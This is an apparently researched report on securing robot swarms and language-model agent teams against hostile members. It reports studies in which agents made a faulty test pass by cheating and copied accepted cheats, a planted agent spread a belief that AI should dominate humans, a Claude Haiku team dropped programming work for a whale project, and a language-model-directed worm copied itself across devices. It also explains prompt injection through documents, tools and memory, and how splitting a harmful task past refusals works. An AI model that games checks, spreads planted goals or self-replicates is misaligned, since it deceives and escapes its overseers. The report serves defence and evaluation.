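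*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier scheme by Strobel and colleagues that used a blockchain. Robots estimated what share of a floor was white and paid a deposit in tokens for each estimate. Robots whose estimates were within 10 percentage points of the swarm's average earned tokens, while outliers earned nothing and eventually could not afford to report.

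The limit was public, so a liar could report 9 points below the average and still get paid. If eight honest robots always report the true value of 25% and four liars do this, the average settles at 20.5% and the contract rejects nobody. With eight liars and four honest robots, the average falls until the honest robots become the outliers.

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter scheme, in which 12 robots vote on the colour of a landmark. Each robot deposits a fixed fraction $K$ of its tokens with every report. The swarm decides once deposits reach two-thirds of the maximum possible from all robots, and the side with more tokens wins. Attackers with a third of the tokens could block decisions under a higher quorum by staying silent, and attackers with less than a third could outvote the honest robots if the quorum were lower.

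Suppose each robot has 30 tokens and $K$ is one-third, so each report requires a 10-token deposit and a decision takes eight reports. Five honest robots outvote three liars, and four robots have not reported yet. The liars lose their 30 deposited tokens to the five honest robots, who also share 120 newly issued tokens.

| Robots | Tokens each, before | Tokens each, after | Group's share, before | Group's share, after |
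|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in the majority | 30 | 60 | 41.7% | 62.5% |
| Three liars | 30 | 20 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Four that did not report | 30 | 30 | 33.3% | 25% |

Issuing new tokens penalises attackers that delay decisions by staying silent. It also penalises honest robots that are stuck or slow, but they can earn their share back. Pacheco and colleagues chose to reduce reputation instead of excluding robots because fault detectors make mistakes.

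In 200 trials with real robots, up to four of the 12 robots attacked the swarm by lying, staying silent, doing both or physically getting in the way. The swarm never agreed on a false answer. One or two attackers delayed decisions by less than 50%, but three or four delayed them much more, partly because they could form a wall in front of the landmark.

In 400 longer simulated trials with four attackers each, the average time per decision fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 as the attackers lost tokens. The attackers won five trials, ending with more than 60% of the tokens. In theory, the scheme can tolerate at most four attackers among 12 members, so a single mistake by an honest member can give the attackers the advantage.

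### Accusing and blocking

Wardega and colleagues' method needs neither tokens nor an estimate of the number of liars. A robot that observes misbehaviour signs an accusation, which the others pass on. It might do this after travelling to where another robot claims to have seen a target and finding nothing there.

Each accusation shows only that the accuser, the accused or both are hostile, since a hostile robot can accuse an honest one. Every robot therefore finds the largest set of accuser–accused pairs in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both members of each pair. In an example with seven robots, of which 1 and 6 are hostile, robot 0 accuses 1, robot 3 accuses 1 and 6, and robot 5 accuses 6. The robots choose the pairs 0–1 and 3–6, which blocks both hostile robots and two honest ones. The blocked honest robots still move towards the target and forward messages, but the others ignore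 their sightings.

Each hostile robot can cause at most one honest robot to be excluded, because every chosen pair contains at least one hostile member. The method catches all the hostile robots if, for every group of them, the number of honest robots accusing members of the group is at least the size of the group. It needs only an $(F+1)$-connected network, and one honest observer is enough to spread news. In simulations of target tracking and clock synchronisation, it scaled to hundreds of robots.

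These guarantees assume that honest robots never accuse one another. Action predictors can't ensure this, so the coastguard should reserve accusations for clear contradictions, such as a drone reporting that it searched an inlet it never visited. A small team can also lose a large share of its honest members. Three hostile drones out of ten could get three honest ones blocked, leaving the coastguard to rely on four.

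### A swarm that admits strangers

Zakir and colleagues developed a system that lets robots join during a mission and lets members vote others out. They call it a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which means that a smart contract enforces the members' decisions. It works in three steps:

1. **Propose.** Robots that suspect a member ask for a vote. The contract waits for requests from half the swarm, and from at least five robots.
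2. **Vote.** Each eligible robot submits a list of suspects. Newcomers can vote only after a probation in which they contribute a set number of valid estimates.
3. **Execute.** After five more blocks, the contract removes every robot that is on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it.

The main simulations began with 12 robots estimating how much of a floor was white, and compared probation periods of one and ten estimates. In the hardest test, all 12 were honest but every newcomer was hostile, and two more joined for each robot removed. The hostile share peaked at about 80% with the longer probation and 100% with the shorter one. Near the end, Zakir and colleagues stopped adding hostile robots, and the share then fell below a third with the longer probation but stayed high with the shorter one. This recovery shows that the swarm can remove hostile robots once they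 stop arriving, but not that it can withstand a continuing invasion.

The voting rule often removed honest robots because it treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, and honest robots' estimates also become similar as they approach the truth. Only the original 12 robots could create blocks, so removing too many of them could stall the ledger and prevent any further removals.

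Zakir and colleagues also ran the invasion test with real robots, starting with eight and growing to at most 24. Swarm size changed in much the same way as in simulation, but they did only one run for each of four settings.

The paper argues that robots can keep their detection rules private, so attackers can't tune their behaviour to stay just within a known limit. In the experiments, however, all the honest robots used the same rule. The subtler attackers were designed to evade the older token scheme, and nobody trained an attacker against the new one.

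### Attackers who wait

Probation and tokens both reward past good behaviour, so an attacker can gain trust by behaving well at first. In the federated-learning simulations by Pacheco and colleagues, hostile robots that began by sending good models gained more tokens than honest ones, and could later use those tokens to manipulate the shared model. In *Swarm Oracle*, a robot could wait for the most reputable robots to report and then copy their reports. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots submit encrypted votes and reveal them only after voting closes. That would prevent copying, but it would not stop an attacker that works honestly until it is ready to attack.

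Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots on their full history, or letting reputation fade with time. Using the full history can let a long good record hide recent hostile behaviour, while letting reputation fade allows a robot that sent false reports to regain trust. Their voting rule used only recent estimates, and none of their tests included a robot that turned hostile later. The coastguard gets more protection from limiting what any single drone can do, however well trusted. The rule that two drones must search an inlet before the team crosses it off works equally well against an attacker with a perfect record.

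### Delay, memory and split networks

Ledgers take time to update. In the *Swarm Oracle* trials, robots created a block about every 10 seconds, and each block took an average of 5.5 seconds to reach another robot over a radio range of roughly 15 cm. This is fast enough for a vote on an inlet but too slow for a policy that acts ten times a second. Memory was less of a problem, since the software ran on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a small, cheap computer, with a 16 GB card.

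A split network is harder to deal with because the separated groups may extend the chain in different ways. When they meet again, the *Toychain* software keeps the version with the higher total score, usually the one with more blocks, and drops the conflicting blocks. Reports in the dropped blocks go back into the queue, but the swarm may have to reverse decisions based on them.

In *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems*, Keramat, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2022) use IOTA, a ledger that stores records as a branching graph. Separated groups can each add a branch and merge the branches later. In a mapping task, run in simulation and with real robots, IOTA handled splits better than Ethereum, the blockchain that most robot studies use. Joint decisions still require two-thirds of a committee to be in contact. If the coastguard's ten drones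 form one committee and split into two groups of five, both groups can keep recording but neither can vote out a member.

### Changing leaders, routes and channels

A moving-target defence changes the system so often that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this defence against attackers who flood a drone with requests or jam a radio link. Each drone has a learned policy that can hand leadership to another drone, send messages by a different route or change the radio frequency, so that the attacker has to find the target again.

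In the most favourable simulated comparisons, the method stopped 34.6% more attacks than the alternatives and cut recovery time by 94.6%. One simulated attacker always targeted the most valuable drone or link, but it needed time for reconnaissance between attacks. An attacker who could quickly identify a new leader from its movements would need less time, which would weaken the defence.

Changing frequencies protects communication from outsiders, but not from a hijacked drone, which receives each new frequency like the rest of the swarm and may even become the leader. The swarm must still change its frequencies and shared keys after excluding a drone, because otherwise the excluded drone can keep listening.

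### From a vote to a policy

Most of these defences protect only a vote, an estimate or a radio link. Discarding extreme values protects an average, tokens protect the answer to an agreed question, and a blocklist protects decisions that depend on members' reports. Only the action predictors and Murimi's detector were built for teams with learned policies, and they raise an alarm but do not repair the policy. Even after a team votes unanimously to exclude a drone, its movements can still mislead the other members, because their policy networks continue to receive observations of it.

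A vote alone does not remove a hostile drone's influence. Murimi removed flagged signals from the learned communication, with mixed results, and in one condition with random noise the removal did statistically significant harm. The coastguard should therefore train its policy with missing members before relying on exclusion. The other drones can then replace their readings of an excluded drone in the search policy, but they still need its true position to avoid hitting it.

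With the invented figures from the earlier sabotage test, excluding an honest drone makes 5 more searches in 100 fail, while excluding a saboteur prevents 49 failures in 100, provided that exclusion removes all the saboteur's influence. The coastguard should therefore exclude a drone once it is more than about 9% likely to be hostile.

A single alarm may not be enough to reach even that level. Suppose one mission in 100 includes a hijacked drone, and the detector flags 95% of hijacked drones and 1% of honest ones. Honest drones are so much more common that a flagged drone has only an 8.7% chance of being hostile. Before deciding, the coastguard can send a neighbouring drone to search one of the suspect's inlets again. Meanwhile, the suspect can keep flying, but its reports should not count towards crossing off an inlet.

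## Protecting teams of language-model agents

Language models are more exposed to false messages than the drones' policy network. They receive tasks, plans and reports in ordinary words, so a false message can give them a new task, whereas it can only push the policy network towards a wrong action. Teams of language models already write software together, and the coastguard might put a model on each drone to decide which inlets to search.

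A language model receives its operator's instructions, messages from teammates and any document it is reading as a single stream of text. Only its training leads it to treat the document as material to work on rather than as orders, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A conventional program, by contrast, keeps commands and data apart, so a well-written one stores a command typed into a name field as a name.

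In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues that agents need free-form messages to handle varied tasks, but that this freedom also creates new threats. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that many older defences depend on messages with a fixed meaning, so their guarantees may not carry over to language-model agents. For example, a drone can take the median of ten positions, but there is no obvious way to take the median of ten written reports.

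### How a hostile instruction spreads

Suppose a team of agents prepares the coastguard's search plans. One agent reads weather reports and shipping notices, others work out routes, and an orchestrator divides up the work. The smugglers could put an instruction in a public shipping notice, tamper with a tool such as a tide database so that its answers contain instructions, or take over one of the agents. If the reading agent obeys the instruction in the notice, it may repeat it in its summary, and the orchestrator then receives the instruction from an agent it trusts.

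According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), agents below an orchestrator carry out its instructions without checking them independently. Authentication is not enough to protect them, because a compromised agent, like a hijacked drone that holds valid keys, can pass on malicious instructions in its normal messages.

A malicious instruction can also outlast the conversation, because agents save notes for later sessions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes attacks that persist in this memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one, the reverse of the usual assumption in computer security. Harmful text that an agent reads can influence everything it does next, while a bad write damages one file.

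### Six agents on a coding project

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an idea spreads through a team of six agents that shared files and a list of programming tasks. The researchers gave one agent hidden instructions to hold a certain belief and persuade the others. This agent could only send direct messages, while the other five could also edit files and run commands. Another language model had rewritten the hidden instructions over many generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

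Each agent worked for 30 turns and kept a memory file. A separate model scored the final files from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file clearly advocated the belief being tested. A harmful belief, that AI systems should dominate humans, spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku agents set up a whale-conservation project instead of doing some of its programming work.

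A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They measured whether agents adopted a belief, not how much damage the agents did. An attacker who only wants one false entry in a search plan doesn't need to make any agent adopt a belief, so the coastguard should also measure errors in the finished plan.

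### How the pattern of connections matters

In a second arrangement, the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which could reach the other four. The belief spread much less, because the infected agent had to convert this go-between before the belief could reach anyone else. If each message had, say, a 30% chance of converting its receiver, an agent that wrote to all five teammates would convert 1.5 of them on average in the first wave. With one go-between, the average would be 0.3 + 0.3 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The experiment may overstate the benefit of the second arrangement, because the researchers had evolved the hidden instructions for the first.

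The number of teammates an attacker can reach directly only partly explains its success. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) compared six-agent networks across six families of language models. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33% of the time in a fully connected network, and 24% of the time when the attacker was on an outer point of the star. The attacker could reach all five teammates in both of the first two cases. The success rate was probably lower in the fully connected network because each member also receives messages from four honest teammates, while the outer members of a star receive messages only from the centre.

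The coastguard's orchestrator is at the centre of a star network, so it needs the most protection. It should not read shipping notices or other outside documents itself.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Bad behaviour can also spread without any hostile instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. Team members could open a record of their teammates' submitted code, labelled as accepted or rejected by the automatic check.

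The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. The results below come from several of them, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw a cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
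| Saw an unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| Saw an accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

In most experiments, Vaid planted a team member that cheated first, to see how the other agents would respond. The planted member only submitted code and gave the others no orders. When it also recommended the cheat in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the recommendation. In an experiment with no planted cheater, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy.

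Agents seem to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, since one sentence about how the check worked led many agents working alone to cheat. The record also shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copied cheats it labelled as rejected. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would miss both effects, because ordinary code contains no such instructions.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the danger depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in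 which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A good result for one model and task is therefore weak evidence about other models and tasks.

The practical advice is to accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and to circulate warnings before accepting it. A warning in the team chat had an effect, but a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost none. Removing rejected work from the record might help more, but Vaid did not test this.

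### Separating instructions from data

The most direct defence against injection is to stop outside text from deciding what an agent does. Hagag and colleagues mention two designs that do this. In a plan-then-execute system, the agent fixes its steps before it reads anything untrusted. A shipping notice can then supply a value, such as a ship's position, but cannot add a step. In a capability-based system, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and what the agent may use it for. Text from the notice could then appear in a report but never in a command to a drone.

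Neither design protects against false content. If the notice gives the wrong position for a ship, the agent will use that position in its plan. A fixed plan also can't adapt to an unexpected but accurate report, which is a significant drawback in a search.

### Limiting permissions and isolating members

The coastguard should not let the agent that reads outside documents command drones or write to shared memory. This limits what the agent can do itself but isn't sufficient, because in the coding experiment an infected agent that could only send messages still influenced agents that could run commands. The reading agent should therefore pass on a form with fixed fields, such as a ship's name, position and time, instead of a free-text summary.

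Dividing work too finely among agents can make a team more likely to complete harmful tasks. Hagag and colleagues gave such tasks to single agents and to teams, in 13 arrangements. With GPT-4o controlling a web browser, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. A team with one orchestrator and one executor completed 5%, but a team with two specialists completed 38% and a team with four completed 31%. Each specialist received a small step that looked harmless, so none refused the whole task. The attacker in these tests was a malicious user, so the figures measure refusal and not resistance to injection. No arrangement was safest for every kind of task. In code-writing tasks, the team with one executor completed more harmful tasks than a single agent did.

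At least one member should therefore check the complete plan against the original request. Narrow permissions are still useful because they limit the damage when that check fails.

Isolation is easier for software agents than for robots. The coastguard can stop a suspect agent and start a fresh copy within seconds, without the behavioural evidence it would want before excluding a drone. Vaid provides some evidence that a fresh start helps. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The coastguard should restore the fresh copy's notes from before the suspect document arrived, so that it does not inherit a poisoned memory.

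### Checking messages before delivery

Many detectors wait for an agent to misbehave and then isolate it, which is too late if it has already leaked a password. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, present a system that checks messages first. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the incoming message and each agent's role, memory and history into lists of numbers.
2. A small neural network passes this information along the team's connections, as a rough simulation of how the message would affect everyone.
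3. A second network, trained only on clean conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting state of every agent and of the whole team. It does this badly when the pattern is unfamiliar.
4. If any reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. It blocks a suspicious message from outside, and asks the sender of a suspicious internal message to write it again.

The threshold comes from the errors on clean conversations. If $m$ is their median and MAD is the median distance from $m$, the threshold is

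$$\tau = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}.$$

When the median error is 2.0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2, the system flags errors above 2.0 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.2 ≈ 2.89. The factor 1.4826 puts this threshold three standard deviations above the mean when errors follow a normal distribution.

The main tests ran three attacks at once on a team of eight agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four patterns of connections between the agents. XG-Guard was the best of the older defences on average.

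| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Hostile instructions through a tool | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered in transit | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| **Average** | **34.6%** | **16.5%** | **5.4%** |

The teams also completed 89.8% of their tasks, compared with 63.8% without a defence. SAIGuard still had the lowest attack success in teams of up to 80 agents, and it worked with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Its advantage was smallest against prompt injection. In star-shaped teams, another older defence, G-Safeguard, let through 7.1% of these attacks, compared with 10.2% for SAIGuard.

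Asking for a rewrite helps only if the sender is honest. An attacker who controls an agent's software can send the same lie again in other words. Shi and colleagues report no test against an attacker who writes messages to resemble normal ones, which is how attackers got past the filters for numerical messages. False alarms also become more likely in larger teams, as they do with drones that monitor one another. If errors were independent and normally distributed, about 1% of honest messages would exceed at least one of the nine thresholds in a team of eight, but about 10% would exceed at least one of the 81 in a team of 80.

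SAIGuard also handles only text. Shi and colleagues say it may miss risks such as instructions hidden in images, and a drone's planner may well receive images.

### Robots with a language model as planner

All these experiments used software agents, so we can only infer how the results apply to robots. Suppose each of the coastguard's drones has a language model that reads reports and camera images and chooses the next inlet, while the existing policy network flies the drone there. This gives the smugglers a new way to attack, because the language model could read words painted on a hull.

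The drone is easier to protect than a coding agent because it needs only a few kinds of command. The planner can output "search inlet 12", "hold" or "return", and a simple program can reject anything else, including an inlet that doesn't exist or is beyond the battery's range. An injected sentence then can't make the planner fly the drone into a cliff. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose letting a language model choose safe destinations for a deceived drone, and that model should likewise choose only from a list that people approved before take-off.

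A deceived planner could send every drone to the far end of the coast using only valid commands. Deception could also undermine the rule that two drones must report an inlet searched, because two planners that run the same model and read the same hostile notice may both report a search that never happened. The coastguard should therefore take these reports from each drone's flight log and detection network, and prevent the planners from writing them.

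### What the October 2026 warnings showed

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, warned about worms directed by language models. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Unlike an injected instruction, it takes over the machine itself. They wrote in October 2026 that small models might be months away from spreading in this way across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

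Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main test, in which the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted the worm on one. With GLM-5.2, a large open model, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Small models managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence. Separately, the team split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 real television boxes, where it ran slowly.

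The forecast assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate, which would bring them level with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the test software had launched the worm, that the worm was instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. His objections are fair regarding how easily such a worm could break into protected devices, but they matter less for the narrower finding that a model can install itself on another machine once it has access.

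On 23 October, Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* presented an expert's warning about AI worms in cars and drones. The Anthropic tests that Nolan describes did not involve either. To get from a television box to crashing vehicles, a worm would have to break into a vehicle's computer, find enough memory there or a connection to a model elsewhere, reach the controls, and then repeat this on other vehicles. Each step is plausible, and ordinary software flaws like those Aleks described in MAVLink might allow the first, but the tests did not demonstrate any of them on a vehicle.

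Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days, which leaves some time to react. At three days per doubling, a worm that started on one of the coastguard's ten drones would need about ten days to reach the rest. The coastguard can use that time only if it can detect the worm and reinstall clean software on every drone. It should also require a login for every connection between drones, which the test machines lacked. The planner and flight controller should run on separate computers, with only the short list of commands passing between them.

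## Judging whether a defence holds

Suppose a contractor offers the coastguard a hardened policy and a detector for hijacked drones, and claims that together they stop 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both figures could be accurate and the drones could still fail to find the boat. Before accepting the claim, the coastguard has to find out which attacks the contractor tried, how strong they were, and what counted as stopping one.

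### Matching the claim to the threat model

The coastguard should start by restating the claim as a row in its own threat model, such as "with one hijacked drone that holds all the weights, the team still finds the boat within three hours in 95 of 100 searches". If the contractor can't name the point of entry, the number of hostile members and the attacker's budget, the claim is too vague to accept.

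A defence built for one point of entry may not work at another. Peng and colleagues tested CAMP, a defence designed for attackers who manipulate the environment, against their attack using hostile bystanders, and it had no effect. They also tried PATROL, a retraining method, but its theory covers contests between two opponents, which limits its use in a team.

### Demanding an adaptive attack

A fixed attack is designed without the new defence in mind, while an adaptive attack is designed to beat it. A defence can perform far better against a fixed attack than an adaptive one.

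*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on defended image classifiers. The attackers could see only the classifier's answers, so they sent long series of slightly altered images. The defence detected images that resembled earlier hostile ones and returned the second most likely label for them, to mislead the attacker. The fixed attacks, BAGS and HSJA, used their standard settings, while the adaptive versions learned by trial and error which settings worked. An attack succeeded if it produced the chosen wrong label with a small enough change to the image.

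| Attack and defence | BAGS succeeds | HSJA succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, no defence | 5% | 100% |
| Adaptive attack, no defence | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed attack, fixed defence | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive attack, fixed defence | 93% | 85% |
| Adaptive attack, defence that learned its settings and then stopped | 30% | 2% |

A tester who used only the fixed attacks would have called the fixed defence excellent. The zero for BAGS was especially misleading, because that attack rarely worked even without a defence. The coastguard should therefore ask how often each test attack succeeds against the undefended team.

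The bottom row is closest to the coastguard's situation. The coastguard's drones fly with a frozen policy, and the smugglers can study their behaviour and adjust, so the test should also let the attacker adapt after the defence is fixed. That row also shows that some defences hold up fairly well against an adaptive attack.

Unlike an image classifier, which makes single decisions, a policy makes a long sequence of them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied defences for KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversarial policy that beat KataGo by exploiting its poor judgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and the defended program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against the defended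 program, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had needed. The retrained attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on the old strategy.

The researchers also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final program beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it. This attacker also used a ring-shaped group. The program had learned to handle the versions of the attack it had trained against, but not the general idea behind them, which amateur players learn easily.

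These attackers could query the program's network as often as they liked. The smugglers would need a captured drone to do that, but the coastguard's threat model includes one. The defences also made attacks require more computing power when the program searched further ahead. It is therefore reasonable to demand that an independent team train a new attacker against the finished defence, with perhaps a quarter of the computing power used to train the defence. The contractor should report the attacker's success at several points during training, because if the attack is still improving when training ends, the test has not established that the defence holds.

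Adaptive tests also reveal differences between defences that look alike. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences against printed patterns and found that PAD stayed robust under adaptive attack, while SAC was easy to bypass. In shared perception, Tao and colleagues cut one defence's success against invented objects by more than half just by choosing better locations for those objects.

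### Searching for coordination failures

The coastguard also needs to know how the team fails without an attacker. The November 2026 method from Gross and colleagues, called DisQ, picks out starting positions where members' reward estimates disagree. If $Q_i(o_i, a)$ is member $i$'s estimate for action $a$, the disagreement in starting state $s$ is

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \right|.$$

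For three drones whose best estimates are 100, 90 and 20, $D$ is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. The tester measures $D$ at 25 random starting positions and sets a threshold that $D$ exceeds at about one position in ten. The simulator then runs only the positions where $D$ is above the threshold.

Gross and colleagues applied this filter to random testing and to a genetic algorithm that searches for bad starting positions. They gave each method 1,000 candidate positions and repeated the experiment 25 times. A run counted as a failure if its reward was as low as the worst 5% under random testing, so random testing has a failure rate of about 5% by definition.

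| Task | Random | Random, filtered | Genetic | Genetic, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member guides another, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| One member guides another, shared network | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Three members spread out, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Six members spread out, separate networks | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The filter saves simulation time but discards failures. In the top row, filtered random testing found 491 failures in 4,310 runs, while plain random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The filter more than doubled the number of failures found per run but lost about 60% of the failures. In the third row, it made both searches worse.

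Checking for a large disagreement only at the start of a run would miss many failures. When two members with separate networks had to spread out, the disagreement was large at the start in only 22% of failures. It became large later in 60% and never did in 18%. Monitoring it throughout a run would help little with a shared network, because it crossed the threshold almost as often in other runs (25%) as in failures (26%).

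The coastguard's drones share one network, so DisQ is a doubtful choice for them. DisQ also needs a reward estimate for every action, which the pursuit drones' policy and critic do not supply. The coastguard can still use the genetic search to find failures and random testing to estimate how often they occur. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because the failure rate in a search for bad cases does not show how often ordinary missions fail.

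### Choosing what to measure

Different measures can rank different defences first. *SafeCoop* (2025) tested simulated cars that exchange messages in ordinary language. Its full defence combines a firewall that checks for harmful content, a comparison with the car's own view, and a comparison between cars. The figures below are for an attack that combined false messages with forged senders.

| Defence | Driving score (higher is better) | Collisions with vehicles | Time taken |
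|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 0.72 | 89 s |
| Firewall only | 49.3 | 0.43 | 102 s |
| All three parts | 52.6 | 0.65 | 108 s |

The full defence has the best driving score, the firewall alone has the fewest collisions with vehicles, and the undefended cars are the fastest. A buyer who sees only the driving score would choose the full defence without learning that it loses most of the firewall's reduction in vehicle collisions.

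Success rate alone doesn't measure how much a disturbance delays a swarm. In the drone searches simulated for *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026), an undisturbed team of eight found its target in 99% of trials. With two faults, the success rate was still 93%, but the average search took 71% longer. Success rate also doesn't measure how much extra work a system needs to recover. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared methods for controlling household robots. Two of them completed 56.3% and 55.8% of their tasks, but one needed 4.8 times as much extra work as the other to recover from disturbances. Both studies used accidental disturbances, so the sizes of these gaps may differ under attack.

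Testing one component alone can make an attack look more or less effective than it is against the whole system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested attacks that had fooled object detectors and found that none of them caused a collision or a traffic violation once the whole driving system was running. Attacks redesigned for the whole system were much more effective. FlyTrap's printed patterns, by contrast, worked better on a moving drone than on recorded video. The coastguard should therefore measure complete searches. Before it sees any results, it should set separate limits for missed boats, search time, collisions and recovery time, because a combined score would let the contractor make up for collisions with faster searches.

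### Repeats, new attacks, larger teams and hardware

Ten successful runs prove little, because a system with a true failure rate of 26% would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in 20. The e-puck2 trial of Adversarial Minority Influence used ten runs per attack, which is enough to show that an attack can work but too few to show that a defence is reliable. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of searches fail, the coastguard needs 59 successes out of 59, or at least 92 out of 93. The runs should use different starting positions and weather, since 59 nearly identical searches provide little more evidence than one. If the contractor retrains the policy, earlier successes no longer count towards the total.

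The tests should include a kind of attack that the contractor did not train against. In the 82,620 experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues, robustness to one kind of disturbance was often a poor guide to robustness to another. The tests should also include combined attacks. *SAJA* (2025) describes an attack that alters both observations and actions. In 10 of 12 settings, this attack did more damage than either alteration alone. Several of the defended teams in that study had performed only slightly worse when random noise was added to their observations.

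Results for a small team may not hold for a large one. Yao and colleagues, for example, found collisions far more often when they fuzzed larger swarms. The contractor should test the full team of ten, and test again if the coastguard buys more.

Simulators leave out much of what determines an attack's outcome at sea. The survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that attack studies had largely ignored delays, sensor noise, physical feasibility and traffic with several learning vehicles. Some of these factors make attacks harder, but sensor noise also hides small attacks from a detector. The coastguard can't attack its real drones thousands of times, but it can record normal flights to measure the detector's false alarms, then repeat a few of the most damaging simulated attacks in a controlled area. If the real drones behave differently from the simulated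 ones, the other simulated results need correcting.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

The coastguard should ask whether the contractor's 5% false-alarm rate is per mission or per check. One false alarm in 20 missions would be tolerable. But if the detector runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm on 5% of checks, each drone will produce one every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour.

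A common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), for example, needs three consecutive frames above its threshold. If each check raises an alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of checks until $k$ alarms in a row is

$$\frac{1 - p^k}{p^k(1-p)}.$$

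The formula gives the time to a false alarm when $p = 0.05$, and the time to a real alarm when $p$ is the detector's success rate during an attack. The table assumes ten checks a second, an obvious attack that trips 80% of checks and a subtle one that trips 30%.

| Alarms in a row | Average time to a false alarm | Time to detect the obvious attack | Time to detect the subtle attack |
|---|---|---|---|
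| 1 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 42 s | 0.3 s | 1.4 s |
| 3 | 14 min | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| 4 | 4.7 hours | 0.7 s | 17 s |
| 5 | 3.9 days | 1.0 s | 59 s |

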